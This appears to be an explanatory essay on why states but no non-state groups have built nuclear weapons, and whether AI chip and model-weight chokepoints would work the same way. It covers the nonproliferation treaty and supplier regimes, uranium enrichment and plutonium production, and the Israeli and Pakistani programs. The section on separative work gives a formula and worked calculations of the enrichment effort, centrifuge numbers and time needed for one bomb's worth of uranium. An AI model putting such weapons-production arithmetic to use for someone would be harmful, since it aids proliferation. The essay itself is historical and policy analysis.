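# Why States but No Non-State Groups Have Built Nuclear Weapons, and Whether AI Chokepoints Would Divide Actors the Same Way

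## States with the bomb, groups without it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. A tenth, South Africa, secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. No non-state group has built a nuclear weapon, though a few have tried.

The reasons only states have built nuclear weapons matter outside nuclear policy too. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips that very few firms can make, and governments have begun to restrict who may buy them. An input that a few suppliers control and can refuse to sell is called a chokepoint, and the material for nuclear weapons seems to be one too. Whether AI chokepoints would stop the same actors depends on what stopped non-state groups from building nuclear weapons, for which there are several competing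 explanations.

Wealth does not explain which states have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea are poor, and both built their weapons while the main exporters of nuclear technology were trying to stop them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that in January 2026 Pakistan had about 170 warheads, Israel about 90 and North Korea about 60. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that North Korea also has material for at least 30 more and is speeding up production. These are outside estimates based on visible forces and on calculations of how much weapon material each state has made. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

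Being a state is not enough either. Iraq worked on a bomb for years with ample money, equipment and a dedicated research team but never finished one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities*.

### What a weapon needs

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. To build one, a state or a group needs fissile material that can sustain the reaction, a working device to put it in, and skilled people with enough time to make both.

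Fissile material for weapons means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither can be mined. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly in fast-spinning cylinders called gas centrifuges. Ordinary power reactors use uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent U-235. Uranium with 20 percent or more is classed as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons-grade HEU typically has at least 90 percent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, enrichment is the main barrier on the uranium route, because the isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive.

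Plutonium forms inside reactors and stays in the used fuel until someone extracts it chemically, a step called reprocessing. American scientists developed reprocessing during the Second World War, and some of their plutonium went into the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out (IAEA, 2022). This is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in processing, so neither is a physical minimum.

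Iran, which has no bomb, has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*. The plutonium alone amounts to about 70,000 significant quantities.

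Estimates of how long it takes to build a bomb depend on the starting point. The IAEA allows seven to ten days for a state that has already built and tested everything except the fissile parts to turn HEU or plutonium metal into finished components, and three to twelve months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use these figures to plan how quickly they must detect a theft or diversion. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an actor starting from nothing would need "probably many years", and that acquiring fissile material would be the most difficult step. It adds that a crude device would be far easier to make than a military warhead, which is one reason experts have never ruled out a terrorist bomb.

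### The barriers against new nuclear states

The central barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or accept such weapons and to let the IAEA check that they comply. Every member keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology and promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

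India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In November, members of Iran's parliament debated leaving, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Iran had not decided to leave.

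The checks, called safeguards, are accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Older safeguards agreements cover only the reactors, fuel or equipment they list, so a state could accept inspectors at one plant and run another without them. In 1971 the IAEA's governing board approved a broader model for NPT members, the comprehensive agreement, under which a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities.

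The treaty also forbids members to sell fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. It doesn't list this equipment, so from 1971 a group of exporting states met under the Swiss chairman Claude Zangger to write a list. The Zangger Committee's list is called the "trigger list" because selling an item on it triggers safeguards. The buyer also had to promise not to use the goods for explosions, and to impose the same conditions if it resold them.

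On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed the deal before the IAEA existed. The United States had provided heavy water, which some reactors need. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

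Washington responded by convening the main exporters, including France, which was still outside the NPT and therefore outside the Zangger Committee. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which added a second, wider set of supplier controls. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, adopted the trigger list and added conditions. Buyers had to protect the material physically. Sellers were to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a buyer could not use a supplied enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the seller's consent.

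Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, drew on British archives to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was incomplete until the 1990s. France would not agree to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale. The members also left out "grey area" goods, now called dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. The group did not meet from 1978 to 1991, when Pakistan was buying such goods for its centrifuges.

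The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 brought the suppliers back together. Iraq had run the program even though it belonged to the NPT and had accepted comprehensive safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, without naming Iraq, describes how a country bought dual-use goods that no list covered and used them to build equipment that the trigger list did cover. In 1992 the group adopted a dual-use list, which the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* traces directly to Iraq. The official who chaired the drafting said suppliers had already known of the problem, and that the war gave them the political support to act. In the same year the group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new sales to non-nuclear-weapon states, and France joined the NPT.

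The IAEA also changed its own practice. Its inspectors had concentrated on the sites that governments declared, which was of little use against a government that built others. In 1992 the agency began asking states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the agency more information and access to look for undeclared work.

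The NSG now has 48 participating governments. It remains voluntary, and each government decides its own export licences. In 2004 its members agreed to require a licence even for unlisted goods if the buyer might intend them for a nuclear explosive. In 2008 they opened the way to civil nuclear trade with India, whose test had prompted the group's creation.

Almost all of these rules target governments, since terrorist groups do not sign treaties or order reactors. The rules that affect such groups most directly are the 1980 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to make it illegal for non-state groups to acquire nuclear weapons.

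### Rival explanations

There are at least five explanations for why non-state groups have failed to build nuclear weapons. They are compatible, so the disagreement is mostly about how much each one explains. They have different implications for AI, because AI has its own version of a factory and of a guarded material, and that material is a file. Developers train a model on many thousands of chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds it can run the model and alter it. Running a model, called inference, also takes compute, but a single user needs far less than the developer needed for training.

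Non-state groups may lack nuclear weapons mainly because they cannot build enrichment plants or plutonium-producing reactors. Industrial capacity does not fully explain which states have the bomb, since Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Iran all enrich uranium and hold no weapons. But if it is what stops groups, chip controls would similarly keep small groups from training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The controls would not separate states from everyone else, because private companies already train such models. A trained model can also be copied at almost no cost, whereas each bomb needs new fissile material.

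If suppliers' refusals to sell determined who got the bomb, chip controls should work for as long as the few supplying countries cooperate, though determined states should slowly get around them. The nuclear evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Five of the ten states that built weapons had tested them by 1964, and Israel probably had them by 1967, all before the NPT entered into force. India's test came before the NSG existed. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea finished weapons after the first NSG guidelines, and it is hard to count the governments that gave up because of them.

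A group could avoid producing fissile material by stealing or buying it, so perhaps no group has built a bomb because the material is well guarded. One bomb's worth is a tiny fraction of the world's stocks, and as far as anyone knows, no group has obtained that much. For AI, this would shift attention from chips to the security of model weights, which are harder to protect. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts that safeguards are designed to detect, and each weapon takes roughly 8 kilograms. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can then make unlimited copies. Security can't keep open-weight models from a group, since anyone may download them.

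Only a state can readily give a weapons program money, territory, staff, legal cover, protection from attack, and years in which to fail and try again. A group in hiding has little of this. Iraq had most of it and still failed, so state backing may be necessary but not sufficient. This explanation applies only partly to AI. A group in hiding could hardly run the data centre that frontier training requires, but it could run a downloaded model on rented machines without any government's help.

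Groups may also have hardly tried to build a bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that all but the most sophisticated terrorists will probably prefer conventional weapons. If only three groups had ever made a serious attempt, each with an even chance of success, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three failed. If so few have tried, the absence of a terrorist bomb is weak evidence that any of the barriers works. Barriers around AI would also face a much harder test than those around the bomb have, because a capable model has ordinary uses and many more people, some of them malicious, will try to get one.

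## Why producing fissile material takes an industry

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about 1.9 billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program, mostly to produce fissile material. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost 1.19 billion dollars and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost 390 million, together 84 percent of the total. Raw materials, mostly uranium, and heavy-water plants bring the share to about 90 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

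Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, likewise told Canadian parliamentarians that "90-plus per cent" of the project's work and money went into making the material, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. He judged that step "well beyond the plausible capabilities" of any terrorist group, but was much less confident that a group already holding the material would fail to make a crude device.

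In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) argued from the same accounts that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of science. He puts the workforce at around 130,000, or nearly one American in a thousand. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". In Wellerstein's account, German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, yet Germany never came close to a production program.

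The 90 percent figure does come from a project in a hurry. Nobody knew at the start which process would work, so the managers paid for several at once. Because nearly three-quarters of all spending went on building plants rather than running them, the average cost of the first four bombs, which Brookings puts at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, is a little misleading. One bomb would have cost nearly as much as four, and a fifth would have cost far less. The cost of the first bomb is therefore what shuts small actors out of such an industry.

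### Enriching uranium

Engineers first turn natural uranium into a gas. An enrichment plant then splits the gas into a small stream with more U-235 and a large stream with less. U-235 is little more than 1 percent lighter than U-238, the main isotope in natural uranium, so one pass barely changes the mix. The plant has to repeat the step many times, which is why early plants were enormous.

The largest plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, used a process called gaseous diffusion. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in a 2025 lecture that its single building covered 44 acres (18 hectares), employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make enough HEU for about 20 weapons a year. Plants like this were hard to hide. CIA analysts discovered a Soviet one after a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of an electrical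 control room, from which they inferred that a large amount of power was unaccounted for (Wellerstein, 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*).

In 1941 the managers of the Manhattan Project gave centrifuge research nearly four times as much money as diffusion, but the machines kept breaking down and the project dropped them in 1944. In the early 1950s prisoners of war in the Soviet Union, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, made centrifuges reliable. Wellerstein, drawing on an earlier history by Kemp, stresses that this took no scientific discovery, only engineering ideas older than the war. Zippe went home in 1956, then repeated the work at the University of Virginia and described it in reports that the US government left unclassified. When the government tried to make the subject secret in 1960, scientists in Europe were already working on it openly.

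In 1960 analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small secret centrifuge plant would need about 4 megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. They thought a highly industrial country such as Sweden could start producing HEU in about 5 years, a country such as Israel or Brazil in 6.5, and a non-industrial country such as Egypt in 8, with help from abroad.

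The National Security Archive (2012), which published these documents, also has Union Carbide's revised estimates from 1964. By then a company team of no more than 15 people had built and run a working set of centrifuges in 15 months. Although so few people had mastered the machine, the company raised its estimates of the time needed to build a plant to 8 years for industrial countries and 9 for intermediate ones, or 5 and 7 if they knew something of the American work.

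### Making plutonium

The plutonium route needs two installations, a reactor and a reprocessing plant. In the reactor, some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The reprocessing plant produces a few kilograms of plutonium and a much larger quantity of radioactive waste.

The reactor is the slow part of the process. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms therefore takes about 8,000 megawatt-days, or nearly eleven months of continuous running for a 25-megawatt reactor. The reactor has to release that heat, usually into a river or through a cooling tower, where a satellite can see it. The Hanford reactors were built on the Columbia River because they needed its water for cooling.

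Reprocessing is expensive because used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, from behind heavy shielding. The process also releases a radioactive gas, krypton-85, and American analysts in the early Cold War sampled the air for it to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making.

Commission staff compared reactors with centrifuges in 1960. They found that reactors had a proven record but needed more specialised equipment, more labour and more uranium, and were harder to hide. They rated the centrifuge "slightly more attractive" to a country that wanted a bomb. Later events support their finding on concealment. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, both before they had started up. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All Spun Up*, both of the older routes required distinctive plants that were difficult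 to conceal, and the centrifuge changed that.

### The work in one bomb's worth

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The measure combines the amount of uranium a plant handles with how far the plant shifts its composition. For a given weight of feed (F), product (P) and waste (W), in kilograms:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

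Here p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. A plant that leaves more U-235 in the waste, or "tails", does less work but uses more uranium.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the tails. Because the U-235 has to balance, the plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and discards 217. The values of V are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, which gives a total of roughly 193 SWU. Twenty-five kilograms of this uranium therefore takes about 4,800 SWU. The IAEA's significant quantity contains 25 kilograms of U-235 alone, which at 90 percent enrichment means 27.8 kilograms of uranium. Producing that takes about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium.

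An early centrifuge of the kind Pakistan used does between 1 and 3 SWU a year, and Iran's copies of it have done about 1 in practice. At that rate, producing one significant quantity takes 5,400 machine-years. A plant with 3,000 machines would have to run without interruption for about 22 months, or 11 months if each machine did 2 SWU a year. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in 2014, which at 1 SWU a year each could have done the same work in three to four months.

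Modern commercial plants are far larger. Goldston, Walker and Glaser's *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* uses a reference plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, which would do the enrichment work for one significant quantity in half a day.

Centrifuges have also improved. Kemp told the MIT students that roughly 2,500 of them, in a hall the size of a high-school gymnasium, can now enrich enough uranium for 20 weapons a year, matching K-25. That implies about 40 SWU a year per machine, so the comparison holds only for the best modern centrifuges, not the ones a newcomer would start with.

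About two-thirds of the effort of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into raising it from 0.7 percent to 4 percent uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. A state with a civilian enrichment industry can therefore do most of the enrichment work for a bomb legally, under inspection, and with customers paying for it. A non-state group has no lawful reason to run an enrichment plant.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programs

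Enrichment no longer takes a plant like K-25, so the industrial explanation for why non-state groups have no bomb needs more defence. The most serious challenge to it is *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, in which Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could stop.

According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp, who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp also used formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines had changed little, but ordinary engineering had advanced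 enough to build them.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp wrote that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that many or most of today's developing countries could arguably find those resources. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen states out of twenty that built enrichment facilities without outside help, and adds that several others could have done so.

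According to Kemp's lecture, the programs took an average of about 24 months to go from nothing to a centrifuge ready for use in a weapons-scale plant, less time than it takes to build a research reactor. The slowest, Australia's, took about six years to produce working technology, with never more than six engineers, none of whom had experience in any relevant field. Kemp compares the engineering to three or four doctoral dissertations.

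Enrichment plants have become cheaper as they have become smaller. Kemp wrote, in a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as 20 million dollars in 2014.

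K-25 cost about 8 billion in 2012 dollars by Wellerstein's conversion. By Kemp's figures it made enough material for 20 weapons a year, so each weapon's worth of annual capacity cost about 400 million dollars. If the smallest useful plant costs 20 million dollars, the bottom of Kemp's range, the price of that capacity has fallen roughly twentyfold and the price of the smallest useful plant roughly four-hundredfold. The fall in the price of the smallest plant matters more for the spread of weapons, and it means that a chokepoint that depends on plant size can weaken even while every control on sales holds.

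Kemp concluded that governments rely too heavily on restricting technology and should address the reasons states want weapons. But Kemp thinks export controls still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and did not argue for abolishing them. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds that controls make a state develop its own machines and spend time on the faults that inevitably appear, which slows a program without stopping it.

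However, Kemp's 24-month average covers only research and development. A state must then manufacture thousands of machines, install them and run them for a year or more, which accounts for most of the gap between that average and Union Carbide's 5 to 9 years. The average also comes from programs that succeeded, so it gives little indication of how often attempts fail.

Keeping the machines running is harder than making one work, even for rich countries. Kemp told the students that Japan built a large enrichment capacity and that almost all of it eventually broke because its engineers kept making the same mistake. State funding doesn't guarantee success either. James Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes an American laser enrichment program that its managers abandoned in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion.

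### Why no group has built a plant

For states, Kemp's history seriously weakens the industrial explanation. If plant size had been holding states back, more of them should have built weapons once plants became small. Only Pakistan and North Korea have joined the list of nuclear-armed states since the early 1980s. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but went no further. Kemp attributed this mostly to politics, arguing that most states value their economic and security ties more than they would value a bomb, and that many seem content to know they could build one.

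None of those restraints binds a terrorist group, which has no trade agreements to lose, so the small plant makes it more puzzling that no group has one. Lack of money can't be the reason, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the jihadist organisation Islamic State each had far more than 20 million dollars.

Every program in Kemp's study belonged to a government. The six Australians, for example, had a lawful employer, a legal supply of uranium, and no reason to fear a police raid if the work took six years. Kemp's evidence therefore shows that the machine is easy to build for an organisation in that position, but not that nearly anyone could build it.

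Time is probably the largest difference. Development takes two years at Kemp's average, making and installing 3,000 early centrifuges takes another year, and running them takes 22 months. That is nearly five years for one significant quantity, if nothing goes wrong. Everything after development has to happen in one place, because an operating plant can't move. Few groups have held a secure site for that long. Islamic State controlled Mosul, a city with a university and workshops, for about three years, and was under air attack for most of that time.

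A non-state group would need only a small team of engineers, but it would have to keep them together for years. It can't advertise for them, publish its technical problems or hire a consultant when the machines fail. If one person on a team of six leaves or talks to the police, the program may be over.

Six tonnes of natural uranium is a small amount for the mining industry, but it is a conspicuous purchase for anyone without a reactor, and a chemical plant has to process it before centrifuges can use it. States with secret programs have had their own mines or a civilian nuclear industry that gave them a reason to buy uranium. A group would have to build that whole supply chain in secret, so it would need to hide more than the centrifuge hall, which is the part that has shrunk most.

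The evidence is mixed on whether a secret centrifuge plant would be discovered. Kemp regards such plants as almost impossible to detect by technical means, and American intelligence has a poor record of finding them. Libya's program went unnoticed for 16 years, China's for about 21 and North Korea's for 26. American agencies did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after it built its first plant. Mistaken expectations explain some of these delays. At a Wilson Center event, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued that the Iranian, Libyan and North Korean programs escaped notice for so long because most Western experts, until the mid-1990s, thought centrifuges were too complex for such countries.

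This is little help to a non-state group. American agencies found the Iranian and Libyan programs by watching people rather than buildings, and police and intelligence services investigate terrorist groups the same way. A state can also continue its program after it is discovered. Washington learned of Iran's program around 1991, and Iran was still enriching uranium three decades later, after long negotiations, sanctions and sabotage. A group whose plant is discovered can expect to lose the plant and its members within days, unless a government is protecting it.

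Kemp identified one difficulty that falling costs have not removed: "States must know how to run a research and development program." Even some governments have failed at this. Libya is the clearest case, and Iraq may be another. The people in charge have to choose a design and stay with it, notice when a subordinate is hiding a failure, and keep the program funded through years without a result. Groups in hiding tend to split work among cells that know little of one another, which protects them from informers but makes it harder to run a laboratory.

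The industrial explanation still holds in a narrower form. Non-state groups are held back less by the lack of a factory than by the lack of the government backing that allows a small one to work. Hardly any group has tested this. Aum Shinrikyo, which had chemists, money and legal status as a religious organisation, looked into mining and enriching its own uranium in the early 1990s but never produced any.

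## How Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got past supplier controls

Israel bought a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France before supplier controls existed. Pakistan bought centrifuge parts that the controls did not yet cover, and North Korea built most of what it needed from published designs. American officials knew of each program years before it produced a weapon but failed to stop it.

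### Israel: a French reactor and Norwegian water

In 1955, soon after returning as prime minister, David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of whether Israel could make nuclear explosives. The job went to Shimon Peres, director general of the defence ministry. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes a disagreement over method between Peres and Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission. Bergmann wanted the country to rely on itself, while Peres thought it had to find a foreign supplier willing to sell nearly everything.

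Bergmann tried the United States first. In July 1956 he formally asked for help with a reactor large enough to make useful amounts of plutonium. American officials answered in September that such a reactor would require stricter safeguards than the two countries had agreed on for research, and Israel dropped the request. It later accepted a small American research reactor at Soreq, partly to hide the real project.

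France had by then agreed in principle to sell a research reactor. In October 1956 French, British and Israeli leaders met in secret to plan an attack on Egypt, and the reactor deal received top-level approval on the sidelines. Soviet nuclear threats during the war made France more determined to build its own bomb and to help Israel build one. Over the next year Peres negotiated an upgrade from the research reactor to a large plutonium-producing one, and the two sides signed in October 1957. The French prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed his approval on the day he lost office and dated it to the day before, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 30, 1957*.

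The American demand for safeguards delayed Israel by about a year and pushed it towards France, which asked for far less. According to Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987), France supplied the reactor, the reprocessing plant and information on weapon design, and Francis Perrin, a former high commissioner of the French atomic energy agency, confirmed this in 1986. As many as 2,500 French people may have lived at Dimona, the site in the Negev desert, by the end of the 1950s. The Nuclear Museum quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh's account that they had to send letters home through a false post-office box in Latin America.

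Israel paid for its reactor partly with money from abroad. Peres later recalled that private donors gave more than $40 million, about half the reactor's cost. When the American secretary of state asked the French foreign minister in 1960 who was paying, the minister said he assumed the money came from the United States. Eisenhower's officials worried that Israel was diverting American aid and tax-deductible donations to the project. They considered withholding economic assistance but apparently never did.

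Dimona also needed heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them and so lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Norway supplied 20 tonnes that it had earlier sold to Britain. Britain no longer needed the water, so a Norwegian company bought it back and had it shipped from a British port straight to Israel. The Norwegian foreign ministry insisted that Israel pledge to use the water peacefully and let Norway inspect it, and Israel agreed in February 1959. Norwegian inspectors came once, in 1961, and found the water still in its drums.

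The reactor started up in 1963. Foreign Policy argues that it must have used the Norwegian heavy water, since no other known source was large enough, and that Israel therefore broke its pledge. This is an inference, but no one has offered a plausible alternative. Britain refused a request for five more tonnes once it knew about Dimona, according to JTA's *Reports of 1950s Israeli nuke deal prove tricky for British government*. The United States shipped 3.9 tonnes in 1963, three years after discovering the reactor.

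### What American officials knew about Dimona

American officials could have discovered Dimona earlier. In April 1958 Bergmann told an embassy official that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant the reactor at Soreq. In June 1959 the Norwegian foreign ministry told William Fullerton, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, about the heavy-water sale, but the record of that meeting did not reach senior officials until December 1960. The embassy first heard of the project in the summer of 1960, from an American businessman who had heard about it from an Israeli oil executive. That September an Israeli official told the American ambassador, who had noticed the site from a helicopter, that it was a textile plant.

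Cohen and Burr believe that the project might not have survived if Washington had found it one or two years sooner, when it could still have pressed France and Norway. French support was fragile. President Charles de Gaulle tried to end it in 1960, then settled for withdrawing government help while French companies finished their contracts.

By December 1960 American intelligence had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of Israel's Dimona reactor. That month Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was only for peaceful purposes. Eisenhower's advisers did not believe him, but they had a few weeks left in office and chose not to confront an ally.

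President Kennedy was tougher and insisted on periodic inspections, as Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* shows from declassified documents. American teams visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Israel arranged the visits in advance, escorted the visitors and never let them see the reprocessing plant, which was six storeys underground, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. The January 1965 team reported no "weapons-related activities" and thought the project was slowing down, according to Haaretz.

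Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published an American assessment from December 1960 that correctly described Dimona as a weapons site that would include a reprocessing plant. Every later American assessment they know of treated the reprocessing plant as an open question until the late 1960s. The inspections may have added to the uncertainty, since each visit that found nothing gave officials a reason to doubt the intelligence they already had.

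Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, according to the history site Bunk. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it secret.

Outsiders also misjudged the size of the reactor. Its official power was 24 megawatts, enough to make at most about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year by the rule of one gram per megawatt-day. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, told the Sunday Times that the reactor was making 40 kilograms a year, which would take about 110 megawatts. Foreign Policy cites a French journalist's report that Israel had persuaded its French supporters to build key components three times larger than the agreement called for.

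### The missing uranium from Pennsylvania

Israel may also have stolen HEU from the United States. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made nuclear fuel, including fuel for navy reactors, in Apollo, Pennsylvania. An inventory in 1965 revealed a shortage, and in 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission put the total shortfall since the plant opened at 178 kilograms of U-235, according to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*. Known process losses could not account for 93.8 kilograms, nearly four times the IAEA's significant quantity. The company paid for the material but maintained that processing losses explained the gap. By the time a later owner had dismantled the plant, the total shortfall had reached 337 kilograms.

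The best evidence for theft is a set of environmental samples that the CIA collected near Dimona in 1968. They reportedly contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. Only the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium to that level, and only for navy fuel of the kind that NUMEC processed. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to Israeli officials. In September 1968 four Israelis linked to intelligence work visited NUMEC's Apollo plant. One of them was Rafi Eitan, who organised the secret diversion of 200 tonnes of natural uranium from Europe to Israel that year. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel.

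Shapiro denied that anyone had diverted uranium, and prosecutors never charged him. FBI agents told congressional auditors that the circumstantial evidence might persuade someone but that there was "no substantive proof". The CIA and FBI had refused to give the auditors documents, and the auditors could not say whether a theft had occurred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. By the end of 1966, NUMEC had lost about 1.2 percent of the uranium it had received. Its bookkeeping was poor, so the missing uranium may have been lost as waste. Hersh reported that investigators saw no meaningful match between the plant's uranium and the traces at Dimona, but Mattson disputes this.

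Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, answer that the company lost a much larger share of its uranium than comparable firms did. They quote a White House official who in 1977 judged the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive". Both writers used to work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed such plants. In *Sometimes major violations of nuclear security get ignored*, Gilinsky later wrote that theft by Israel was beyond reasonable doubt. Mattson's summary, "strong but not incontrovertible evidence", is fairer, because the CIA has not released its sampling data, the witness spoke fifteen years after the event, and a trace of uranium in the soil cannot show how much arrived or by what route.

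The uranium would have been most useful to Israel before Dimona was producing enough plutonium. Israel did not need it to become a nuclear power, so the dispute does not change how Israel got past the controls. The dispute matters more for the security of existing material. Atomic Energy Commission staff admitted in 1966 that their accounting relied on companies being honest and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion. If there was a theft, the thief had an intelligence service and, quite possibly, help from people inside the company.

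### Pakistan: shut out of plutonium

Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971, and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. The next month President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's leading scientists in Multan and told them to build a bomb.

Pakistan's first plan resembled Israel's. It had a Canadian power reactor near Karachi, and in 1974 it contracted with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. Unlike the Dimona deal, this sale was public, and IAEA safeguards were to cover the plant. After India's 1974 nuclear test, American officials doubted that safeguards would be enough. In 1976 Henry Kissinger pressed France and Pakistan to cancel the sale. Canada stopped supplying the Karachi reactor at the end of that year, and France backed out in 1978.

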